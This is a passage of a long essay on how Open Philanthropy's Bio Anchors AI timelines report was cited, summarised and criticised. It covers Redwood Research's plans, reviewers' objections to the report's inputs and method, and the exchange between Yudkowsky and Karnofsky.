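Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI alignment, was the grantee most likely to plan around Cotra's forecast. Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants to Redwood, totaling $9.42 million, and dates this support to 2021. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's three-person board with its chief executive, Nate Thomas, and Paul Christiano, one of the two advisers whose discussions with Cotra had led to the report.

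In October 2021, Redwood Research, which then had ten staff, spent several days answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. Buck Shlegeris (2021), its chief technology officer, gave most of the answers. He said that Redwood most often asked Christiano and Cotra herself for research advice.

Shlegeris mentioned the timelines report once, when someone asked how alignment research might look in five or ten years. He said that people had recently begun to write up arguments about the future of AI much more clearly and carefully, and gave Cotra's report and one by Carlsmith as examples. He did not cite a date from Cotra's report. Earlier in the same answer, he said that in five or ten years "we might have a clearer picture of AGI timelines" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), so he evidently did not think Cotra had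 settled the question.

Redwood's plans, as Shlegeris described them, would have made sense under a wide range of AI timelines. Its staff were trying to modify a fiction-writing language model so that it would never continue a story by describing an injury. They paid people to find inputs that made the model fail, then trained it on those inputs. Shlegeris wanted to work out the practical details of such methods so that AI companies would find them cheap and convenient to adopt. He did not expect the result to carry over directly to far more capable systems.

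Shlegeris also described what he would want if theorists announced next week that they had solved alignment. He would want researchers to apply the solution to the most capable models available, fix whatever went wrong, and do it again every year. Whenever a company came to build AGI, it could then hire people who already had practice. He compared this to a fire drill and mentioned another name for it, an "anytime alignment plan". Such a plan is attractive because it does not require knowing when AGI will be built.

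Two people asked him to imagine that Redwood had failed, one by 2027 and the other by 2035. He gave several possible reasons, including poor management, projects that proved too hard, confusion about the problem, and companies that found the safer methods too inconvenient. He never suggested that Redwood might have misjudged how much time it had. His estimate of about a 25% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI covered the whole century.

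An organisation may not say everything it thinks in a public question session, and Redwood did share an important assumption with Cotra. It worked mainly on "prosaic" alignment, preparing for advanced AI built with methods much like today's. Bio Anchors is likewise about enlarging the neural networks of 2020. Someone who expected TAI to need several new ideas and another fifty years would have had less reason to experiment on current language models. But many people held that assumption without the report, and Christiano, who probably influenced Redwood's approach more than anyone outside its staff, had helped start the discussions that led to the report. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months.

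### How other documents used it

The lightest uses of the report were passing mentions like Redwood's, links, and entries in reference lists. Lennart Heim's series on computing power and TAI, from September and October 2021, links to the report in its summary and first two parts. The 2020 and 2021 editions of an annual review that compares AI safety charities for donors also link to it. Two papers, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), include it in their references.

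*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, introduced a measure of AI progress based on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, counted in the time a person would need. In an appendix on earlier work, METR's researchers credited Cotra and Carlsmith with relating training computation to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks that AI would need to do. Cotra's horizon is a guess about training, and a longer one means that TAI would take more computation to train. METR's measure is related, but it comes from testing finished systems, so a longer horizon means that AI has improved.

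Other writers summarised the report without changing it. The most detailed summary is Epoch AI's visual guide from June 2022. It appears to swap two of Cotra's weights by mistake, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. Cotra had given detailed feedback on the guide, which suggests how hard it was even for careful readers to keep track of so many inputs. The guide also repeats Epoch AI's finding that an influential OpenAI analysis overstated how fast the computation used in training was growing, and its advice to be cautious about projecting trends in such inputs for decades.

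Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls Cotra's exercise "particularly detailed" and briefly explains its four inputs. It then sets her forecast beside others, including surveys and Davidson's later model, and concludes that existing forecasts support a wide range of timelines. Kokotajlo had warned against treating Bio Anchors as one entry in a collection, and the paper comes close to doing that. The approach is reasonable for a safety plan, since a plan that works across the whole range does not depend on any one forecaster being right.

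The 2026 survey *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls Bio Anchors the most "mechanistically rigorous" approach to forecasting AGI. It also calls such models fragile, because modest changes to the inputs can move the predicted date by decades.

Only a few people reused the model with different inputs. Shah did so within a month, and Kokotajlo built his own timelines as a variation on Cotra's. Alexander recalculated the date with several new assumptions. In 2023, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt re-examined only the anchor on which Cotra had spent the least time, in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*. They worked on it for about ten hours a week over two months, in a mentorship programme connected with Epoch AI.

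Sorting these fifteen documents and forecasts by the heaviest use each made of the report gives the following count:

- **Cited it (seven):** Redwood's question session, Heim's series, the two charity comparisons, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.
- **Summarised it (four):** Karnofsky, Epoch AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.
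- **Used the model with new inputs (four):** Shah, Kokotajlo, Alexander, and Ahuja and Schmidt.
- **Used it to set a plan (none).**

The boundary between the first group and the others is uncertain. For five of the seven citations, the evidence is a link or an entry in a list of references. This shows that the writer knew of the report, but not how much they relied on it, so some of those five may have used it more heavily. Even so, the last group is empty, which is striking for a forecast that people treated as a common starting point.

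### Plans that depend on a date

Epoch AI reported in 2022 that the results had "anecdotally" informed work in AI governance, but gave no example of a project that would have gone differently without them. It thought the results had probably greatly influenced the views of many safety researchers, though few people had read the whole report, which runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Some people may also have used the report for personal decisions. Judging by titles in LessWrong's list, they linked to it in discussions of how to prepare financially for AGI, how to bet on short timelines, and how much good a career in AI safety would do. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, linked to the report in September 2022 when it announced prizes for essays that might change its views on AI.

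The funder would have moved towards slower work if Cotra had found no plausible case for timelines shorter than thirty years. This is the best-documented plan that depended on the forecast.

A grantee could have reasoned in the same way. Around the end of 2022, an adviser on AI governance published a strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum that depended on whether AGI arrived before or after 2030. In the earlier case, he thought, fewer than fifteen companies were in a position to build it, and national governments would probably act too slowly to help. He therefore recommended that safety advocates concentrate on those companies and recruit senior researchers, or highly motivated young people who could contribute within a few years. If AGI was coming later, he thought they should do more to build a broad community, form ties with researchers in China, and work with governments.

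Cotra's model put the chance of TAI before 2030 at only about 8%, so anyone who accepted her figures could have told which half of this advice to follow. The adviser did not base his 2030 dividing line on her figures or anyone else's. He chose that year because it was easy to remember and seemed a sensible place to separate the near term from the longer term.

A reader objected to the whole approach, arguing that nobody should "have a timeline" in the sense of a single date, because the uncertainty is far too large. The reader said that moving the median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points, and should hardly affect what anyone does. The reader thought it better to ask which actions would help if AGI arrives in 2030, and what their downsides would be if it doesn't. The adviser agreed that a large funder should plan for the full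 range of dates, but thought this would take too many resources for an individual or a small organisation. He thought it more practical for them to pick a year and try to have their part of the problem solved by then.

This disagreement may explain why so few strategies are based on Bio Anchors. Cotra's forecast spread its probability over many decades. A foundation with billions of dollars can divide its money across that range, but a group of ten people mostly has to choose one thing to work on, and her forecast is compatible with nearly all of their options.

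## Objections from reviewers and colleagues who kept the framework

Cotra's colleague David Roodman wrote a critical review of the report in April 2020, five months before she made it public. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says she posted the report after an internal review. Roodman and several people outside the foundation who later published criticisms accepted her basic approach of asking when somebody could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI). They disagreed with her about how to combine the anchors, how much computation training would take, and how quickly prices would fall and algorithms would improve.

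Most of these criticisms reached the public late. Roodman's review appeared in a folder of public reviews only in 2022, and a summary was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on September 14, 2022, according to the dated links under *Draft report on AI timelines*. By then more than a hundred posts and comments had linked to the report.

### Combining anchors that contradict one another

Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors' probability distributions, giving 20% weight to the short-horizon anchor, 30% to the medium-horizon anchor, and so on. Roodman found this "ecumenical" approach pragmatic and humble, but thought it wasted information. In his view, since the anchors are all meant to estimate the same number and they contradict one another, a forecaster should look for the value that best reconciles them.

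A standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions together at every point, then rescale the result so that it adds up to one. If the distributions are bell curves, the result is another bell curve. Its mean is the average of the original means, each weighted by its precision (one divided by the variance).

Suppose the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors were bell curves centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging them gives two separate humps, while multiplying them gives a single hump centred on about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Roodman admitted that it was weird for the answer to land between the two measurements, far from either, but explained that this is the least unlikely value if both are informative.

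If all six anchors had that spread, multiplying them would give a centre near 2 × 10^34 FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's distribution. But the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the chance that 10^31 FLOP is enough would fall almost to zero. The two methods differ most at the early end of the forecast, which the foundation cared about most.

When the summary appeared, several readers defended Cotra's method, and they were right about the mathematics. Her anchors are rival hypotheses about the first transformative model, which may need short-horizon or long-horizon training, but not both. Multiplying the anchors' probability distributions could favor values between them that none of the hypotheses supports. It would make sense only if each anchor were separate evidence about the same hypothesis.

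Roodman did not insist on the multiplication and used it mainly to argue for a single framework that would combine ideas from several anchors. The framework has two levels of training. The lower level is the training of one neural network, which corresponds to what an animal learns as it grows up. The upper level is the search for a good design, which AI researchers carry out by training many networks and evolution carried out over many generations. On this view, the lifetime anchor describes a single training run and the evolution anchor describes the whole search, so they are no longer competing estimates. The framework is more useful than his statistical point because a forecaster can use it to decide what to estimate next. Cotra nevertheless kept the separate anchors and the weighted average in the version she published.

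### Whether any anchor is high enough

Jennifer Lin, an outside reviewer, wrote *A review of the bio anchors report* in April 2022. It won $20,000 in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and she then posted a link to it on LessWrong that October. She examined two of Cotra's assumptions: that neural networks like those of the time could become transformative if developers made them large enough, and that the amount of computation evolution used sets a rough upper limit on how much TAI could require.

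On the first assumption, Lin objected to an argument from the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a large enough simple network can match any continuous function as closely as you like, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network or that the network will be small enough to build. Lin also pointed to recent theoretical work on what simple networks can learn, and suggested that similar work on other designs might show, in a principled way, that some of them could never acquire certain abilities. When a commenter thought she had shown this for the more complex networks that developers use, she clarified that she was not claiming to have done so.

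In her second argument, which would do more damage to the forecast, Lin questioned whether as much computation as evolution used would be enough to find something as good as the human brain by trial and error. A programmer who wants to repeat evolution's search must first decide which designs to search through. If the range is too narrow, it may leave out whatever makes brains work, and if it is too wide, the search may never succeed, even with far more than 10^41 FLOP. Lin argued that nobody knew how to define a range that avoided both problems.

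A commenter on LessWrong traced the dispute to how likely it is that the brain has some "special sauce" that a search would miss. He took Lin to put the chance at about 50%, whereas Cotra put it near 10% and he himself thought 5% was generous. He suspected that the estimates differed because of intuition.

The date depends heavily on the corresponding input in Cotra's model, the probability that every anchor is too low. If that probability stayed at 50% all century, the chance of TAI by 2100 would drop from 78% to about 40%, and the median date would move into the next century. Lin tried to defend a figure that Cotra had thought indefensible, but the argument does more to show that a case for the lower figure is incomplete than to show that the higher one is right.

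The contest's judges thought her criticisms were central but complained that she hadn't explained how people who must make decisions now should form a view without fully supported arguments. Her review does suggest research that could reduce the uncertainty, but that would not help someone in 2022 who had to choose a date.

### Kokotajlo's lower requirements

Kokotajlo, who praised the framework more than anyone, disagreed strongly with Cotra's inputs. He had spent a few months with the report, adjusting its spreadsheet to see which of their disagreements affected the date most. The largest was over how much computation training would take with 2020 methods.

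Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit research group, turned this disagreement into a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). In it, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016. DeepMind then trains its StarCraft program with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-3. Kokotajlo described what might happen over the following five years to help readers judge how likely TAI would be.

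About half of Cotra's distribution lies below 10^35 FLOP, which implies about a 50% chance that this much compute would be enough to train TAI. Kokotajlo thought the true chance was much higher. He calculated that raising it to 80%, while keeping the shape of the distribution below 10^35 FLOP the same, moves the median date for TAI to the late 2030s, about 15 years earlier.

He was arguing about the smaller amounts of compute that developers would reach first, and did not expect anyone to have 10^35 FLOP soon. If 10^35 FLOP is very likely enough, more of the probability has to go to amounts below it, including the first six of those 12 orders of magnitude. By Cotra's own figures, developers could afford those six by about 2034.

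Accepting the 80% leaves only 20% for everything that would require more than 10^35 FLOP. That includes most of the long-horizon anchor, all of the evolution anchor, nearly half of the medium-horizon anchor, and the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra gave these about 50% in total. Someone who agrees with Lin will find 20% far too small, so Kokotajlo and Lin disagreed with each other much more than either did with Cotra.

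Years later, Kokotajlo recalled going through the spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with a date and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo said that in his case, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

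He was relying on memory, when early dates had become much more popular. But his recollection fits the question he asked Cotra in January 2021, in which 2032 was the alternative to 2050. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, about halfway to his.

### Prices, algorithms and missing uncertainty

Cotra called her forecasts of prices, budgets and algorithms "tentative and unstable" and encouraged readers to make their own. Matthew Barnett did so in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, which he posted on LessWrong in February 2022. He considered Cotra's report the most useful one on AI timelines, but thought it should hardly change anyone's mind about when transformative AI will arrive.

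Barnett's main objection was that Cotra had used a single value for each of these inputs in each year. The final forecast therefore includes the uncertainty in the 2020 requirement but not the uncertainty about future prices, so it is narrower than it should be. Before 2020, Barnett had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he saw no reason to change that estimate after correcting for the missing uncertainty.

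The missing uncertainty also affects late dates more than early ones. In 2025, the medium-horizon anchor requires about 13 million times as much compute as the largest budget can buy, a gap of about 24 doublings. At Cotra's growth rates, the gap shrinks by about 1.4 doublings a year and closes in 17 years, ignoring her limits on spending and algorithms. It would take 13 years at 1.8 doublings a year and 24 years at 1.0. An error of 0.4 doublings a year can therefore bring the date forward by four years or push it back by seven.

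Replying to Barnett, Kokotajlo pointed out that more uncertainty should also raise the chance of TAI by 2030. The objection therefore gives little reason to ignore short timelines, even though it makes very long ones more plausible too. Kokotajlo hoped that someone would add the missing distributions to Cotra's spreadsheet.

Barnett also thought there was an 80% chance that Cotra's forecast for the price of computing was too optimistic. She expected the price to return to its faster long-term trend, arguing that the trend had survived several changes in hardware and that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on the previous one. He found the first reason weak and the second weaker, and expected the price to go on halving every three to four years, or to fall even more slowly.

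If the price halves every three and a half years and nothing else changes, the crossing date for the medium-horizon anchor moves from 2044 to about 2052. This makes the objection substantial, but smaller than Lin's or Kokotajlo's.

A commenter who worked in a field close to chipmaking thought computing prices might fall even more slowly. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020. If both trends continued, by about 2080 one factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year, so factory costs have to stop growing that fast well before then. He thought that if factory spending had been driving the fall in prices, the price of computing might halve in closer to 20 years than three and a half.

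Others were more hopeful about the growth of computing power. Kokotajlo suggested that the price of computing for AI could fall faster than the price of computing in general for the next few years, perhaps ten, because of specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic. Heim, who had written the series on computing power and TAI, also expected that faster connections between chips could keep useful computing power growing.

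Barnett also disputed Karnofsky's claim that Bio Anchors pointed to TAI this century however you ran it. He thought this would mislead readers, because with Cotra's conservative inputs the median doesn't fall until near the end of the century. He also rejected the idea that better algorithms would make up for slower hardware, because researchers would have more reason to improve their algorithms but less computing power to test them.

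### Hobbhahn's revised inputs

Marius Hobbhahn changed more of the model than Barnett did and reached an earlier date. He wrote *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* in late 2022 for the Future Fund's essay prizes, but the fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it could award them. He said he had listed his disagreements with Cotra before calculating the date, and would have argued for a later date if the calculation had produced one.

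He thought the computing power needed for TAI would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, not every 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition models, and language models seemed to be improving faster. The study also left out gains from software that helps programs make better use of AI chips. AI had also begun to speed up its own development, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks.

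Cotra limited how far each compute requirement could fall, which reduces the effect of faster algorithmic progress in her model. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement reaches its limit in about 2040 and becomes affordable in 2044, so making it halve faster doesn't change the 2044 date. If the limit is also removed, the date moves to about 2039. Anyone who agrees with Hobbhahn about algorithms therefore has to consider these limits too.

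Hobbhahn also expected a transformative model to need less computation than a human brain. People learn from little data and cannot split their learning among many copies of themselves, so he thought the brain might have to be larger than a neural network doing the same work. He set the model's computation at about a third of the brain's, while Cotra had set it at ten times the brain's. A smaller model also needs less data, so by her formula this change alone reduces the computation needed for training about 500-fold.

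He cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% and the genome anchor's from 10% to 1%, and moved most of the difference to the lifetime, short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. With all his changes, the median was 2036. A more aggressive set of inputs gave 2032.

Like Barnett, Hobbhahn objected that Cotra used fixed values for prices and algorithms where she needed distributions. He widened his own forecast by judgment instead of adding distributions to the model, partly to allow for wars, pandemics and economic crises. This "independent impression", his view based on the arguments alone, had a median of 2041, five years later than that of his best-guess version of the model.

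Only one of Hobbhahn's changes moved the TAI forecast later. He assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.8 years, but in December 2023 he wrote that this was probably wrong. He had compared chips by their speed at fairly precise arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use less precise arithmetic and circuits designed for it. Measured by speed at that kind of arithmetic, prices were falling faster than he had assumed. This also weakens Barnett's objection about prices, and Kokotajlo had suggested something similar in reply to Barnett. By then, Hobbhahn's median for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier.

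### The cost of simulating an environment

Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that Cotra's evolution anchor counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Neurons respond to what happens around them, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, just as a program that learns Go by playing has to keep track of the board.

Sempere didn't know how much computation simulating the environment would add. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, which is tiny compared with Cotra's estimate of 10^25 for all the world's nervous systems, but a detailed model of a whole planet could need vastly more. He thought most readers should change their beliefs by only 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much they relied on the evolution anchor.

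Cotra had discussed the problem of how much computation a model's training environment would need in the report. Supplying text, images and video to a model took almost no computation, and running a computer game took about as much as running the AI that played it. She thought the model itself would probably account for most of the computation even in a rich simulated world, but she wasn't confident.

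One commenter asked whether simulating a planet would fit within Cotra's estimate for the evolution anchor. If the environment could use 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second, less than half of what the neurons use, every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would get about 10^12 FLOP per second. That is roughly what a good graphics card provides, and it might be enough for quite detailed physics. But if each of the 10^21 nematode worms needed its own graphics card, the total would rise by about seven orders of magnitude. Another commenter replied that simulating an environment might not become cheaper as quickly as training a neural network, so the evolution anchor might take longer to reach than Cotra had assumed.

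Both agreed that this mattered little for the overall forecast. The anchor has a weight of 10%, and developers could not afford its median requirement until the late 2070s. Removing it would therefore cut at most about ten percentage points from the chance of TAI by 2100 and barely move the median. The objection matters more for people who treat evolution as a near guarantee that enough computation will arrive this century, as Karnofsky came close to doing in his summary.

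In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the missing computation but made little progress. In the version they posted in March 2024, they instead started from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. Ege Erdil had earlier converted this energy into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that nothing in nature came close to that limit, so they used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They considered both figures upper bounds because most living things process information less efficiently than people do.

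Their lower figure is a fifth of Cotra's 10^41, a tiny change on a scale of 22 orders of magnitude. The close agreement between such different methods is reassuring, but it doesn't settle Sempere's question, because a limit on the computation nature performed is not a limit on the computation needed to simulate nature. The work came out of a mentorship programme run by Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022.

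Cotra never published a revised edition of the report, so none of these objections changed the inputs in the public model.

| Critic | Public from | Tie to Open Philanthropy | Objection | Effect on the forecast | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | September 2022 (written April 2020) | Employee | Averages anchors that contradict one another | Narrower range, similar centre | Cotra kept the weighted average |
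| Lin | October 2022 (written April 2022) | Outside reviewer | Every anchor may be too low | Later; at 50%, the median falls after 2100 | Cotra had put the chance at 10% |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk | Requirements too high | Earlier; late 2030s from one change, about 2030 from all | Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022 |
| Barnett | February 2022 | None stated | Fixed values hide uncertainty; prices fall too fast | Wider and later; about eight years for the medium-horizon anchor | Kokotajlo noted that early dates also become likelier |
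| Hobbhahn | Late 2022 | None stated | Algorithms improve faster; models can be smaller; fixed values hide uncertainty | Earlier and wider; median 2036 | He withdrew his point about slower hardware in 2023 |
| Sempere | 2022 | None stated; had criticised its grants | Evolution anchor omits the environment | Slightly later | Cotra had judged the cost probably small |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | March 2024 | Programme co-run by a grantee | Evolution anchor slightly too high | Very slightly earlier; 2 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP | None |

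## Objections that rejected the method, and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can work out when advanced AI will arrive from facts about brains or evolution, however careful they are, so he did not think better inputs could fix Cotra's model. He wrote the essay as a dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and with a character called "OpenPhil", whose lines he made up. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than transformative AI (TAI), but the difference hardly affects the argument.

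Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. He had no part in Open Philanthropy's forecasting, but the foundation had given MIRI millions of dollars in grants between 2016 and 2020. He went further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), where he said he believed that the foundation's timelines were badly derived and had controlled funding.

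### Computation in brains and in machines

Yudkowsky thought the date of AGI depended on three things. The first is the available computing power, which anyone can plot on a graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power it takes to build AGI with a given amount of knowledge, and he thought people knew almost nothing about that. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were certainly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

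Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Yudkowsky objected that the brain shows only how much computation evolution needed, and that engineers use very different methods. He compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently cells and computer chips use energy. In his view, the same prediction about computation sounds reasonable only because we don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will.

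He was nevertheless confident that a machine could match a brain with less computation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A fast chip can do the same steps one after another, and it can also run some computations that slow parts working in parallel cannot imitate. He also pointed out that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. That figure is about energy, so it supports his conclusion only indirectly. It shows that evolution can leave a lot of room for improvement, but not that the brain wastes operations on the same scale.

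Karnofsky answered later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI's abilities tracked its power use the way they track computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, to have shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and to be starting to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He also thought engineers were more likely to match the brain's computational efficiency than its energy efficiency.

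This is a good answer to the analogy because it gives evidence for treating computation differently from energy, but the evidence is rough. Cotra compared DeepMind's StarCraft program with a honeybee, which performs about as much computation and seemed to her about as impressive. Alexander, who summarised the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, had no idea what that meant, given how different their abilities are. Karnofsky's points also give more support to the claim that more computation makes AI more capable than to the claim that AI will become transformative at about the size of a brain.

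### The record of earlier forecasts

Much of Yudkowsky's essay is a history of similar attempts. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 2 × 10^16 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation evolution had used, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off.

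The person who counted evolution's operations thought Moravec was wrong to ignore the computation needed to design a brain. Cotra's model avoids both mistakes by estimating the computation needed to train a neural network, but Yudkowsky thought she had only chosen another irrelevant number. He also included a failed forecast of his own from 1999, when, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself far beyond human level.

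Yudkowsky also cited a rule, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, published in 2020, fit the rule at about 2050. Yudkowsky suggested that her estimate of algorithmic progress was so loosely constrained that the model could produce whatever date felt reasonable. That estimate was a weak point, since Cotra had admitted doing very little research on it.

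Readers disputed Yudkowsky's main example of a failed forecast, which was Moravec's. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, whose book predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and that a $1,000 home machine would do so by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would have its large effects sometime between those dates. Another commenter found a passage in which Moravec expected machines to equal humans within forty years, or by 2028. If they were right, the forecast had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

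Karnofsky took Moravec's forecast to be 2010 to 2020 and still found it impressive compared with what he saw as most people's intuition, that such AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. He guessed from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's own median was between 2025 and 2040. If so, Moravec was off by five to thirty years about a technology that nobody yet knew how to build.

Platt's rule is only roughly true. Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Cotra's price forecasts, fitted a line to past predictions and found that a forecast made in 2020 should have put AI more than thirty years away. When he dropped all predictions later than 2100, a cut he called very arbitrary, the median forecast put AI 25 years away. Karnofsky thought it would have been fair to say only that "a few decades" is a suspiciously common answer.

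As Alexander noticed, the history is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view of Cotra's date. Yudkowsky said Moravec had expected AI too soon. If Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake, her date should also be too early, but Yudkowsky thought it was too late.

### New methods

Yudkowsky expected Cotra's date to be too late because people keep learning cheaper ways to build AI and rarely forget them. By 2050, he thought, researchers would have had time for several large changes of method. He expected them to use a method whose cost nobody could yet estimate, rather than train a model with 300 trillion parameters using a faster version of the 2020 procedure.

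Cotra had included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky did not think that halving the computation needed every two or three years could account for new methods. He tested the rate on the past. It implied that researchers using only methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation. It also implied that they could have built a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's AlphaGo used.

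Yudkowsky found this impossible to believe. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and more computation often did not help. A team that won a film-recommendation contest in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models, which seems odd today. Yudkowsky explained that nobody then had a standard way to use a lot more computation to produce one much better model.

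Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and MIRI, wrote the most influential reply in the comments under the essay. He pointed out that the computing power used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He therefore thought computing power explained more of the progress. More computing power also helps researchers find new methods, because they can run more experiments and try ideas that only work on a large scale.

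Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether a 1960s chatbot like Eliza could ever compete with GPT-3, given enough computing power. Mark Xu replied that each method improves with more computation up to a point and then levels off. Xu added that a new method mainly raises that point, and that researchers usually find one soon after they have the computing power to use it. Kosoy thought this might justify using the brain as an upper limit. But she didn't see how it justified the three neural-network anchors, which together have 65% of the weight in Cotra's model and assume that the methods of 2020 will keep working at the size of a brain.

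Christiano used data from chess to compare progress in hardware and software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. The old program on modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computation. By that measure, hardware had mattered much more than software. But for matching the best programs of 2015, software matters far more, because almost no amount of hardware would make the old programs that good.

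Christiano's second comparison is the closer one, and it favours Yudkowsky, because estimating how much computing power TAI would need with 2020 methods is like estimating how much a 1995 chess program would need to play at the level of 2015. Shulman's argument still gives forecasters a reason to watch computing power, since new methods tend to appear when there is enough of it, but it does not show that anyone can calculate how much will be enough.

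Karnofsky thought a completely new approach was possible but would not bet on one by 2040. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. He suspected that AI researchers had changed methods more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. He also doubted that the first AGI would use computation more than a hundred times as efficiently as the brain, even if such a machine was possible in principle.

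### Whether the date was too late

Yudkowsky reluctantly used two biological figures himself to argue that Cotra's date was too late. If researchers in 1960 had been given unlimited computing power, their quickest route to AGI might have been to imitate evolution, which would have taken about 10^43 operations. By 2020 they had gradient descent, which improves a network through many small corrections to its parameters, and he thought it had reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. Further knowledge should bring the requirement closer to the computation needed to run a single brain. He called this a clever argument for people who insisted on using biology, and did not recommend using it to calculate a date.

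Near the end of the essay, the "OpenPhil" character points out a contradiction. Yudkowsky doubted that a brain-sized version of GPT would work at all, and expected such models to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, AGI might take more compute than Cotra estimated, and he couldn't say that her estimate was predictably too high. Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice" in this. He still thought biological estimates were almost useless for predicting AGI, and separately, his own understanding of AI led him to expect it sooner than Cotra did.

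Yudkowsky's objections to the method do not by themselves give a reason to prefer an earlier date. He declined to give a median date because he thought naming years did more harm than good, though he acknowledged that he acted like someone whose median was well before 2050. He wanted people to discard the model and plan for no more than two years' warning.

### A bound on the date

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra did not make, that developers would use the methods of 2020. She had argued that by the time developers could afford to build TAI with those expensive methods, somebody would probably have built it, either that way or more cheaply. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point about cheaper methods is one reason to treat that date as a rough upper limit.

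He had explained this use of the model shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, accepting that TAI would almost certainly not come from one enormous training run and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He also qualified the comparison with climate models that he had made in August, because climate models are meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out some things that will almost certainly matter.

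What he took from it was a sense of which probabilities were reasonable:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
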